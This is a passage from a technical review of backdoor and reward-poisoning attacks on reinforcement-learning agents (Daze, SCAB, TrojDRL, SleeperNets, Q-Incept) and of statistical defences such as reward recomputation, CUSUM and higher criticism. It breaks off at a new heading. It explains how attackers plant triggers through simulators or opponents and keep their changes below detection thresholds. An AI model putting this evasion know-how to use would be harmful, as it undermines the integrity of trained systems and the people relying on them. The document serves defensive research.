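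### Daze changes what follows an action

Q-Incept requires access to the training machine's data. Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, requires only that the victim train in a simulator built by the attacker. Robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state, but the user's own code often calculates the reward. When it does, the attacker can't see or change the rewards.

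The malicious simulator adds the trigger to a small share of observations. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulation continues as though the trigger had never appeared. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The paper calls the agent "dazed" during these steps. Random actions earn low reward in almost any useful task, so the victim's own reward function penalizes the agent for not taking the target action.

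Suppose the attacker wants the warehouse robot to wait in front of a yellow sticker. If the robot goes forward instead, it will move erratically around the corridor for a few steps and reach the packing station late. Its rewards are correct for everything that happened in the simulator, so reward recomputation would give a residual of zero on every step.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* proves that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal in the original task. The agent loses nothing by taking the target action, but if it takes any other action it is dazed and acts at random, so the best policy always takes the target action. An agent that follows this policy is never dazed, so the rest of its experience matches the untampered task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. This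 can fail in individual states, for example where two paths are equally long, but a dazed agent will usually soon reach a state where random actions lower its return.

The table shows simulation results at β = 1%, averaged over five training runs. Half Cheetah is a two-legged runner, and Reacher is a robot arm that moves to a target point. In Intersection, a wheeled robot has to let another robot cross first, and in Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table.

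| Task | Attack success rate | Benign return | Clean agent's return | Dazed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | 1.7% |

Benign return was close to normal on most tasks. The largest loss was about 11%, on Waiter, but returns there varied so much between runs that an owner could easily attribute the loss to chance. In the first three tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag appended to the observation, which is probably easier to learn than a visual pattern and would be easy for a defender to notice. In the two robot tasks, the trigger was a plus-shaped object in the camera image, and the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time.

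The poisoning rate understates how much the simulator interferes, because it counts triggered steps but not dazed ones. In Half Cheetah, dazed steps outnumbered triggered ones two to one. The attacker can also use more dazed steps in place of triggered ones. In Hopper, doubling the setting that controls how long the agent stays dazed raised success from 86.87% to 95.16% at β = 0.25%. Raising β to 2% instead, with the original setting, gave 85.81%.

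The backdoors in the Intersection and Waiter policies also carried over to physical robots. When a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling, the Intersection robot drove into the robot it should have waited for, and the Waiter robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos, plus velocities recorded in a couple of runs, so there is no success rate for real hardware. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents this as the first case of a reinforcement-learning backdoor triggering harmful behaviour in real robots, but that is doubtful because *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reported a backdoor on a real TurtleBot3 robot a month earlier, in January 2026.

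Daze's main trace is a mismatch between the agent's chosen action and the next state. During dazed steps, the robot's movements don't match its commands. When the agent takes the attacker's target action, the practical version of the attack returns the ordinary observation without advancing the simulation, so a command to accelerate produces no movement for one step.

Developers often randomise simulators, adding sensor noise and disturbing actions so that the policy will cope with the real world. An attacker could pass off the dazed steps as part of this randomisation. The paper recommends simulators whose code the user can inspect, though it acknowledges that inspection can fail.

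### SCAB uses only legitimate moves

Developers often train an agent with third-party opponents or simulated drivers. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a third-party agent can plant a backdoor in the agent being trained using only moves that the rules allow, an attack called SCAB (supply-chain backdoor).

The trigger is a short series of moves by the supplied agent, such as standing still for four steps. If the learning agent responds with the series of actions the attacker wants, the supplied agent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist. The learning agent collects real points for this, and nobody alters an observation, a recorded action or a reward. The supplied agent uses its own view of the game to infer the learning agent's response, with more than 99.5% accuracy in the games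 tested.

SCAB's headline result is that it activates over 90% of triggered actions after poisoning 3% of training experiences, but only one of the twelve combinations in the main results reached 90%. That combination was Boxing with a network that has memory and a common learning algorithm called PPO, which had a success rate of 91.3%. The other eleven ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%.

Networks with memory were more vulnerable in every comparison. In Boxing and Surround, a game in which players try to trap each other, the backdoor activated 83.2% to 91.3% of the time in networks with memory, compared with 33.8% to 67.3% in networks that saw only the latest ten frames. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the agent's response and its reward, because a network with memory can connect the two more easily. The attack was weakest in Pong, where a player can do well while paying little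 attention to the opponent.

The 3% figure may also understate how much SCAB affects training. In the published algorithm, 3% is the chance that the supplied agent starts a trigger at any step of normal play. Normal play would then last about 33 steps on average before a four-step trigger, so trigger moves alone would take up roughly a tenth of the training steps. The steps in which the supplied agent loses on purpose would add to that share.

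Liu and colleagues report no noticeable differences in overall training statistics, such as episode length and return, when the trigger setting is 1%. But episode length appears to differ in their Surround results, where the average episode lasted 1,241 steps in clean training and 1,837 under attack, with 95% confidence intervals that are far apart. Episode lengths were similar in Pong and Boxing. The attack can also lower benign return. For Pong with PPO and no memory, it fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3% setting, while the trigger worked only 34.4% of the time.

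Further training against normal opponents weakened the backdoor only slightly. In Surround, success fell from 83.2% to 69.5% after 128,000 additional steps.

A defender might do better by examining the supplied agent. To run the attack, the agent must keep a running total of its own rewards and switch between playing to win and playing to lose, which is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation that future attackers might remove or conceal. For now, an opponent is suspicious if it has extra code for tracking its score, or if it plays well in general but plays badly after a particular exchange of moves.

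### Where each attack leaves traces

The table compares the evidence that each attack leaves during training. It assumes that the defender has honest records to compare against.

| Attack | Rewards | Actions | Transitions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Two fixed values, at regular intervals | Stronger version overrides the agent's choice | None | The same added patch on every poisoned step |
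| SleeperNets | Values that can fall far outside the range, with changes in consecutive pairs | None | None | Trigger added after the episode |
| Minimal-distortion attack | Many small changes across ordinary and triggered states | None | None | None; the trigger is a rare natural state |
| Q-Incept | In-range extremes, with linked changes one step earlier | Stored action differs from the executed one | Next state does not fit the stored action | Trigger added after the episode |
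| Daze | None; rewards match what happened | Simulator executes random actions in place of the agent's | Random movement after disobeying, a frozen step after obeying | Trigger, and a separate marker on dazed steps |
| SCAB | Genuine, but unusually easy to earn after certain exchanges | Supplied agent repeats a fixed series, then plays to lose | None; all moves follow the rules | No added pattern |
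| Direct editing of the trained network | None | None | None | None |

The last row covers a kind of attack described in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), in which the attacker changes the parameters of a trained network without using any training data. Even a perfect record of training would show no sign of the attack, so a defender would have to examine or test the network itself.

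## What can checks on individual rewards catch?

A defender who can read the training buffer can test each reward separately, but how much this catches depends on what the defender already knows about the rewards. Older attacks often use rewards outside the task's possible range, so a defender who knows that range can detect those rewards. To detect a change of 0.01, the defender usually needs the reward function itself.

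### The range rule

The range rule from the 2025 paper by Rathbun and colleagues compares each reward r with the task's natural limits:

$$D(r) = \begin{cases} \text{adversarial} & \text{if } r < R_{\min} \text{ or } r > R_{\max} \\ \text{benign} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule would flag the Q\*bert rewards of −5 and +6 from the older attacks. It takes two comparisons per reward and doesn't affect training. Because it has no false alarms, a single flag means there is either tampering or a bug.

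That matters because the rule can miss most of an attack. In a game with rewards from 0 to 1, only TrojDRL's −1 penalties break the rule. As the agent learns the backdoor, it takes the target action more often, so nearly all later alterations are +1 rewards, which the rule allows. But if only 1% of TrojDRL's 20,000 altered steps received the −1 penalty, the defender would still have 200 flags, and one is enough to stop the run.

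The reward limits have to come from the definition of the task. If the defender takes them from the training buffer, the attacker's values become the limits. Taking them from early records, before the tampering began, causes false alarms because an untrained agent may not have reached the best rewards yet.

In some tasks, the range is too wide for the rule to help, even against the older attacks. In the Bitcoin trading task from the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues found that TrojDRL succeeded 93.3% of the time with altered rewards of only ±0.05. If the reward is the day's return, as is common in trading tasks, this is a 5% gain or loss, which is not unusual for Bitcoin. On Highway Merge, by contrast, TrojDRL needed rewards of ±40 to reach 57.2%, which the rule would flag immediately.

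An attacker who knows the rule can also choose values that pass it, as Q-Incept does. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that starts only once the agent's performance levels off. It then replaces the reward for the target action in triggered states with a high one, and they suggest using the largest positive reward seen before the attack began. With the learning algorithm PPO, the attack reached a 98.3% success rate on Hopper.

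It is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the changed rewards, because the attacker also optimises the trigger and sometimes overrides the agent's action. In the standard CartPole task, every unpoisoned reward is 1, so the suggested replacement would change nothing. Li and colleagues still report 99.99% success there with PPO. Either they used a larger reward, which the range rule would catch, or the attack barely depended on the reward change.

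If a task gives only a few distinct rewards, the defender can tighten the range rule by flagging any reward that isn't one of them. The warehouse robot earns 1 for reaching the station and 0 for every other step, so this check catches a small change such as 0 to 0.01, which the range rule misses. It also raises no false alarms. It can't catch an attacker who swaps a 0 for a 1, and it doesn't work for tasks like Hopper, where rewards vary continuously.

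### Clipping and normalisation

Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with that limit. With limits of 0 and 1, a reward of +6 becomes 1 and a reward of −5 becomes 0. Many training programs already clip rewards to keep learning stable. Clipping doesn't flag the rewards it changes, so an owner who relies on it never finds out that someone tampered with the run.

Rathbun and colleagues measured the effect of such limits indirectly. They made each attacker keep altered rewards between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and chose settings for SleeperNets and TrojDRL that pushed the rewards as far as those limits allowed. A victim who clipped rewards at the same limits should see similar results, but they did not test this. The table gives average attack success rates over five training runs.

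| Task | Target action | Higher β | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Lower β | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 0% | 4.42% | 0.1% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 0.05% | 84.0% | 53.4% |
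| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 99.3% | 0.05% | 100% | 99.1% |

On Q\*bert, the limits clearly weakened both attacks. Without the limits, Rathbun and colleagues recorded 100% success for SleeperNets and 98.4% for TrojDRL at β = 0.03%, a tenth of the higher rate in the table. The difference between the two attacks under the limits may be due to chance, because SleeperNets' result at the higher rate has a standard deviation of 39.3 points.

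The value gap accounts for most of the difference between games. When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can make the target action's immediate reward at most 1 higher than another action's. That is enough in Breakout, where standing still loses little future reward, but often not in Frogger, where one wrong move can end the attempt.

Clipping therefore protects only some tasks. A related mathematical study, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), examines which linear MDPs (tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features) are vulnerable to reward poisoning and which are intrinsically robust.

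With a third of the poisoning, however, both attacks did much better in Frogger and Pacman, and the backdoor appeared in nearly half of triggered states. The value gap doesn't depend on β, so it can't explain this directly. Perhaps an agent that sees few triggered steps estimates their values badly, while one that sees more learns accurately that the target action isn't worth taking. The 0% for Frogger therefore doesn't show how well clipping protects in general.

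Clipping also has to happen after the tampering, so it must be the last step before the learning algorithm uses the reward. Many programs clip each reward as it arrives from the environment, but an outer-loop attacker edits the record after the episode ends. This is probably how a reward of +6 could appear in Q\*bert, where standard training setups already limit the rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that SleeperNets and TrojDRL fail if the victim clips or normalises rewards to between 0 and 1. That is right for clipping, but it doesn't follow for normalisation that rescales rewards, for instance by dividing them all by a measure of their spread, because rescaling shrinks the value gap along with the attacker's bonus. In their example, the rival action is worth 99 and the target action ends the episode. Suppose the attacker gives a bonus of 100. Dividing every reward by 100 brings the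 bonus down to 1, which is in range, but it also brings the rival action down to 0.99, so the target action is still worth more.

One common form of clipping can even make a small change larger. The scheme that Mnih and colleagues used for Atari games turns every positive score into 1, so if an attacker adds 0.01 to a score of 0 before clipping, the agent receives a reward of 1.

### Recomputing each reward

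If the defender has the reward function R and trusts the data that goes into it, reward recomputation gives an exact residual for every record:

$$e_t = r_t^{\text{recorded}} - R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

When R is deterministic, an unaltered record has a residual of zero apart from rounding, so the size of the reward and the range of the task no longer matter.

Suppose that the warehouse robot's owner adds a reward of 0.1 for each metre the robot moves closer to the packing station. In one step, the robot goes from 3.20 to 2.85 metres away, which earns 0.035. An attacker changes the record to 0.045. That value is well within the range, and since progress can take any value, a list of permitted rewards wouldn't help either. Recomputation gives

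$$e = 0.045 - 0.1 \times (3.20 - 2.85) = 0.01$$

If the computer stores distances as 32-bit numbers, rounding changes this reward by less than 0.0000001. The defender can set the tolerance τ at 0.000001, more than ten times the rounding error, and still catch the attacker's change, which is 10,000 times τ.

The tolerance also limits what an attacker can do by staying below it. If no reward moves by more than τ, the discounted sum of all the changes can't exceed τ/(1−γ). The attacker can raise the target action's value by at most that much and lower a rival's by the same amount. A reward-only attack can therefore make the target action the best one only if

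$$\text{value gap} \;\le\; \frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With τ = 0.000001 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.00002, so the attacker could induce only actions that are almost as good as the best one. Carelessly setting the tolerance to 0.01 would raise the limit to 0.2, more than the 0.09 the robot loses by waiting in the original version of its task. The guarantee assumes that the agent estimates values accurately. Tiny changes could still alter which action a badly trained network chooses, though hardly reliably.

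Recomputing every reward can be expensive, for instance if each one takes a long physics calculation. The defender can then recompute a random sample instead. If the attacker altered m records and the defender checks a fraction q of the buffer, the chance of finding at least one altered record is about

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

In a run of 80 million steps, a random sample of 8,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one of TrojDRL's 20,000 altered steps. At BadRL's poisoning rate, which amounts to 2,400 steps, the chance is 21%, and the defender would need to sample about 100,000 steps to reach 95%. If an attack changed most of the rewards slightly, recomputing the first few sampled rewards would probably reveal it. Recomputation therefore works best against small changes spread over many steps, which are the hardest for the range rule to catch.

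### Published schemes for verifying rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest published scheme. It applies to bandits, a simpler setting in which the learner chooses among actions but there are no changing states. In each round, the learner can accept the reported reward or use one of a limited number of checks to see the true reward, through a secure channel or an audit.

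The attacker keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and reports 0 whenever the learner picks anything other than the attacker's chosen action. Over T rounds, this ruins the learner's performance with a number of alterations that grows only as log T. Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner can restore normal performance with an expected number of checks that is also proportional to log T, however much the attacker alters, and that no learner can achieve normal performance with fewer. Going from a million rounds to a billion would increase the number of checks by only about half.

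The guarantee depends on being able to make more checks when needed. If the cap on checks grows more slowly than T and the attacker has no cap, full recovery is impossible.

This result doesn't carry over to backdoors, and the lack of states in bandits is only part of the reason. The scheme limits regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action. A backdoored agent loses almost no reward while the trigger is absent, so a learner could meet the regret guarantee and still have a backdoor. A defender would have to aim the checks at rare and unusual states, and the bandit theory doesn't show how to find them.

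No published study seems to have tested reward recomputation, or any other record of where rewards came from, against a reinforcement-learning backdoor. Studies of backdoor attacks tend to test other defences, such as the two that Li and colleagues tried against TooBadRL, both of which look for the trigger. The case for recomputation therefore depends on the arithmetic, which is sound when its conditions hold.

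### When recomputation fails

The condition that fails most often is probably that a reward function exists. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some robot-control and recommendation systems get their rewards from human feedback, and a user can give malicious ratings. The defender can ask another person to rate the same behaviour, but an honest disagreement would look the same as an attack.

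In other cases, the reward function exists but the defender can't see it, for instance because a supplier calculates the reward and returns only the number. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this case, where the agent sees only poisoned rewards and has to infer what it can about the true ones.

A learned reward function (a network trained to predict people's ratings) is easy to rerun, but rerunning it can only reveal changes made to a reward after the network produced it. If the attacker poisoned the network's training data, the recomputed reward is wrong in the same way as the recorded one, so the residual is zero.

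Recomputing rewards can also miss tampering if the attacker changes the inputs. In the corridor example, the attacker could change the robot's final distance from 2.85 to 2.75 metres along with the reward. The formula would then give 0.045, which matches the recorded reward. The next record would still start at 2.85, so a careful defender could notice the mismatch, unless the attacker edited that record as well. Recomputing the reward with distances from a separate source, such as a tamper-evident log, would catch the change. It would not help against Daze, which disrupts what happens in the simulator and leaves the rewards correct.

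The defender has to check the rewards in each batch just before the algorithm learns from it. Rathbun and colleagues' attack on DQN altered only the batches drawn from the replay buffer, so recomputing the stored rewards would have missed it. An attacker who controls the training machine could still disable the check or change the batch afterwards, so both the check and the learning step have to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

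Noise causes a different kind of failure, in which the check still works but its results are inconclusive. Suppose the defender recomputes rewards from a second distance sensor whose errors give honest residuals a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.06 flags about 0.3% of honest rewards, but only 0.6% of rewards an attacker raised by 0.01. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 flags 66% of the altered rewards and 62% of the honest ones. At either threshold, a flag on a single reward is very weak evidence that it was altered.

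## Can statistics over many rewards reveal small changes?

An average of many noisy rewards can be strong evidence of tampering, because random errors tend to cancel out and a consistent change does not. In the example of the second distance sensor, where the attacker's change was half the standard deviation of the noise, an average over 25 altered rewards would reveal the change about 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The main difficulty is identifying which rewards were altered, so that they can be averaged together.

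### Estimating the expected reward

A defender who can't recompute rewards can estimate them with a reward model, which is a network trained to predict the reward from the state and action. The estimated residual is

$$e_t = r_t - \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$$

where r̂ is the model's prediction. If the reward also depends on where the action leads, the model can take the next state as an input too.

The defender has to train the model on trusted records, such as those from a simulator they control. A model trained on the poisoned buffer can learn the altered rewards as if they were normal. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 records of the warehouse robot waiting in front of a yellow sticker, and the attacker has added 0.1 to each reward. A model fitted to these records predicts an extra 0.1 for waiting there, so the residuals average zero. If the attacker had altered only 100 of the 1,000, the model would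 predict an extra 0.01, leaving residuals of about 0.09 on the altered records and −0.01 on the others.

Fitting on poisoned data therefore hides an attack best when the attacker changes every record of a state-action pair by the same amount. The minimal-distortion attack comes close because a network calculates each change from the state and action alone.

Defenders have used trusted data this way outside reward poisoning. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on an agent's learned model of its environment, describes De-Pois, a detector that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021. De-Pois trains a "mimic model" on clean samples and uses it to identify poisoned ones, without assuming a particular attack.

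A model trained on clean data can still mispredict rewards in triggered states, because clean data may contain no such states. If the trigger is a rare natural state, the defender can collect rewards there in a trusted simulator. An artificial trigger is harder to prepare for. A network that takes camera images as input might respond unpredictably to a sticker it has never seen, whereas a model that predicts reward from the robot's distance to the station would be unaffected by it.

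### Why a histogram of rewards misleads

If we watch only the overall distribution of rewards, without a model, we can miss an attacker's small changes because the distribution also changes as the agent learns. If the warehouse robot picks *forward* and *wait* at random, it takes four steps on average to reach the station, so its average reward per step is 0.25. A trained robot takes two steps and averages 0.5. An attacker who raised 0.3% of the rewards by 0.5 would move the average by only 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the change caused by learning.

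Comparing the histogram with one from a clean run is of limited help, because two clean runs can learn at different speeds and settle on different strategies, so their histograms can differ without any poisoning. Residuals avoid most of this problem. The robot's reward for going forward from a given cell is the same whether it does so rarely or often, so the average residual of clean rewards stays at zero when the robot's behaviour changes.

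The exception is when learning takes the agent to states outside the reward model's training data. A game-playing agent may reach the second level only after a million steps. If the trusted data covers only the first level, the residuals will shift at that point even if no one has poisoned the rewards. The defender therefore needs trusted data from a competent agent as well as an untrained one.

### How many rewards a test needs

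Suppose honest residuals have a standard deviation of σ and the attacker adds Δ to each of n rewards. The average of n honest residuals has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The defender raises an alarm if the average exceeds z_α such standard deviations, where z_α sets the false-alarm rate. To catch the attack with a given probability, called the power of the test, the shift Δ must exceed that threshold by another z_power standard deviations. Solving for n gives

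$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_power is 0.842. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the formula gives 6.18/0.25, or about 25 records. The sensor example has the same ratio of change to noise, so it needs the same number.

This assumes the defender knows which state-action pair to test. If there are 100,000 candidate pairs, testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction divides that rate by the number of tests, which raises z_α to 4.89 and the sample size to about 132.

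| What the defender tests | Share of tested records altered | False-alarm rate per test | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known state-action pair | 100% | 5% | 25 |
| Each of 100,000 pairs | 100% in the altered pair | 0.00005% | 132 per pair |
| All rewards pooled together | 0.3% | 5% | 2.7 million |

Searching through 100,000 pairs requires only about five times as many records per pair as testing one. Mixing altered records with unaltered ones raises the requirement far more. If the attacker altered a share f of the tested records, the average moves by only fΔ, so the required sample size grows by a factor of 1/f². The 25 records become about 2,500 at f = 10% and 2.7 million at f = 0.3%.

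The 132 records may never accumulate. With camera images, an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. If an attack on the scale of BadRL's spread its 2,400 altered steps over 100,000 pairs, each pair would average far less than one altered record. The defender therefore has to group similar states, and the test works well only if some group contains mostly altered records. A group such as "waiting with something yellow on the floor" would work, but only a defender who already suspects yellow stickers would think of it.

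The pooled test also needs an accurate reward model. It has to detect an average shift of 0.0015, so the model's average error must be smaller than that, however much data the defender has. If the model's predictions are 0.0015 too low on average, honest data will eventually trigger the alarm. In the small tests, if the defender estimates a pair's expected reward only from trusted records of that pair, that estimate is noisy too, so the test needs about 50 trusted records and 50 suspect ones.

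### When the attacker changes nearly everything

The minimal-distortion attack spreads small changes over many ordinary states, so a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger. Suppose the attacker raises the reward by 0.05 in half of 100,000 pairs and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half, with σ = 1. The changes cancel in the pooled average, and testing a single known pair would take about 2,500 records.

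The defender can do much better by averaging the residuals for each pair, squaring each average and adding up the squares. Squaring stops the increases and decreases from cancelling. With five records per pair, or 500,000 in total, the attack would raise this sum by 2.8 of its standard deviations, which is enough for slightly more than 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

However, this attack raises the sum by only 1.25%, so the defender has to know the noise level very precisely. The reward model's error in a typical pair must also be below 0.05, because its errors are squared and added in the same way. For small changes spread over many states, the reward model's accuracy probably limits detection more than the number of records does.

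### Adding up evidence during training

The tests so far look at a fixed batch of records. A defender who wants to stop a poisoned run early can use CUSUM, a method for detecting changes in a stream of measurements that dates from 1954. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

For each record, the defender adds the residual to the total, subtracts the allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The defender raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. To catch an increase of Δ, the defender usually sets k to Δ/2. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, unaltered records then lower the total by 0.25 each on average, while altered ones raise it by 0.25. A second total with the signs reversed catches decreases.

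With h at about 31, standard approximations give an average of one false alarm per 80 million records, and an alarm after about 120 consecutive altered records. The defender doesn't need to know when the attack starts, which helps against late-starting attacks such as TooBadRL.

But the altered records have to follow one another in the stream. If they are scattered and make up 0.3% of all records, the unaltered records between them keep bringing the total back to zero. The defender can lower k to 0.00075 to match the tiny average shift, but detection then takes about 3.2 million records at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than pooling. CUSUM therefore works best with a separate total for each group of similar states.

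The defender also has to choose k and h without knowing the size of the attack. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that knowing the best threshold is a strong assumption for outlier detection in general, especially when the attacker adapts.

Running the test throughout training matters because the altered rewards may be concentrated early on. In the attack from *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, the attacker alters a reward only when the learner departs from the attacker's policy or reaches a state that policy wouldn't visit. Both happen less often as training continues, so records from late in training could look almost clean. On tasks that the paper classes as intrinsically robust, the total change needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so evidence should keep accumulating. These results concern attacks on a whole policy in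 tasks with a simple linear structure, and it isn't clear how well they apply to backdoors.

### Can the records be checked against themselves?

Without trusted data, a defender can still test whether the rewards for the same action stay consistent over time. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) presents such a test for bandits, whose actions are called arms.

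The test keeps an interval around the average reward of each arm. After n pulls, the interval extends above and below the average by

$$w(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\log\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}$$

where N is the number of arms and δ is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The intervals calculated at different times should all contain the arm's true average. If they have no point in common, the learner raises an alarm.

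With 10 arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width w is 0.36 after one pull and 0.056 after 100. If an arm's first reward is 1.0, its first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36. If an attacker then lowers the average to 0.5 by the hundredth pull, the new interval runs from 0.444 to 0.556 and does not overlap the first. An average of 0.6 would pass the check because the two intervals would still overlap.

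Older bandit attacks unevenly lower the rewards of every arm except the attacker's target arm. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, Wang and colleagues found that their test detected one such attack with high probability, usually soon after it began. They also proved that if the first reward from the first arm exceeds the target arm's true average by more than w(1), an undetected attack on UCB1 or ε-greedy, two common learning algorithms, will very probably fail. In the example, the attacker could never push the first arm's average much below 0.64 without triggering an alarm, so the learner would keep preferring it to a target arm with an average of 0.5.

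The test doesn't detect an attacker who shifts an arm's rewards by the same amount from its first pull onwards, because all the intervals move together and still overlap. Wang and colleagues used this to build an attack that succeeds when the first arm's first reward is low enough, and in their simulations it ran undetected to the end. They also constructed other learning algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, so attacks aren't always limited by that condition.

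The blind spot probably matters more for backdoors than for bandits. When an attacker creates a triggered state by adding a sticker, every reward recorded for that state is poisoned, so the rewards could be consistent and still wrong. The defender would need either a trusted reward model or a way to match the triggered state with the same state without the sticker.

The minimal-distortion attack may be easier to catch this way. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker that keeps adjusting the reward changes during training, increasing them when the target action looks too poor and reducing them once it looks good enough. The same state and action could therefore earn different rewards early and late in training. A defender could look for this inconsistency without any trusted data, although nobody seems to have measured how large it is.

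Training in several environments at once also provides a comparison. *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes this together with a check on the variance of rewards. This approach should help when the attacker can reach only some of the environments, but making the same change in all of them would leave no disagreement to detect.

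### Rare and weak changes

Sometimes the defender has only a long list of residuals and no idea how to group them. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies this problem for n independent measurements with normal noise, where a small share ε may have shifted upwards by μ standard deviations. The task is only to tell whether ε is zero.

Their method builds on a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at every significance level α up to some maximum and keep the largest discrepancy:

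$$HC = \max_{\alpha}\; \sqrt{n}\,\frac{(\text{share significant at } \alpha) - \alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

A defender can count how many reward residuals exceed each of many cutoffs and compare each count with the number expected from noise in unaltered rewards. They don't have to know how many rewards the attacker altered or by how much.

Some attacks are too rare and too weak for any test of this kind. Donoho and Jin write the altered share as ε = n^(−b) and the shift as μ = √(2ρ log n). When b lies between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible only if ρ exceeds a boundary:

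$$\rho^*(b) = \begin{cases} b - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < b \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ (1 - \sqrt{1-b})^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4} < b < 1 \end{cases}$$

Above the boundary, higher criticism separates poisoned data from clean data almost perfectly as n grows. Below it, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a missed detection tends to 1 for every test, so even the best test does no better than random guessing.

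At BadRL's poisoning rate, an attacker alters 2,400 rewards in a run of 80 million. If the attacker raises them all by the same amount, b is 0.57 and the boundary is at 1.62 noise standard deviations. But the boundary applies in the limit as n grows, and even 80 million records are too few for it to be accurate. The table gives the largest expected excess at any cutoff up to 5, in standard deviations of the honest count.

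| Size of each change (noise standard deviations) | Most revealing cutoff | Expected excess above that cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 3.0 | 5 | 11 |

In theory, the alarm threshold is about 2.4 for this many records, though a practical test needs a somewhat higher one. The attack therefore becomes detectable when each change is around 2.5 to 3 noise standard deviations. A change of 0.5 standard deviations is far too small for any test to detect. Even a change of 3 standard deviations would not stand out by itself, because the largest of 80 million residuals from unpoisoned rewards should be between 5 and 6 standard deviations.

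Simpler tests are good enough when the attacker altered either many records or very few. The plain average can reveal the attack if more than about √n records were altered, which is roughly 9,000 here. TrojDRL altered 20,000, which an average could detect if each altered reward rose by at least 1.1 noise standard deviations. If the attacker altered fewer than about 95, Donoho and Jin's theory implies that checking the largest residual works as well as higher criticism.

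The impossibility result applies only to a defender who looks only at the values of the residuals. Suppose the same 2,400 altered records, each changed by 0.5, all fall in a group of 24,000 records that share some feature of the observation. The group's average shifts by 0.05, which is 7.7 times its standard deviation. That shift would be obvious even after correcting for testing 100,000 groups. Knowing the right feature matters far more here than choosing the right statistical test.

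Higher criticism also requires knowing how residuals are distributed when rewards haven't been poisoned. A reward model's errors often have more extreme values than normally distributed noise, which would look like an attack. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews extensions of the method, including cases where the shifted measurements also vary more or less than the others. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) covers tests that can be used when the noise distribution is unknown. One approach assumes only that the noise is symmetric and looks for an imbalance between high and low values. It could miss an attack that raises some rewards and lowers others equally, because that would preserve the symmetry.

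A defender might combine several measurements for each record, such as the residual and features of the image. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give the best possible tests in that setting.

Detecting an attack and finding the altered records are separate problems. Donoho and Jin describe conditions under which a test can detect that some measurements have shifted, but no method can identify which ones. A defender in that position could reject the whole training run but could not pick out the altered records to remove or correct them.

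### Can an attack be impossible to detect?

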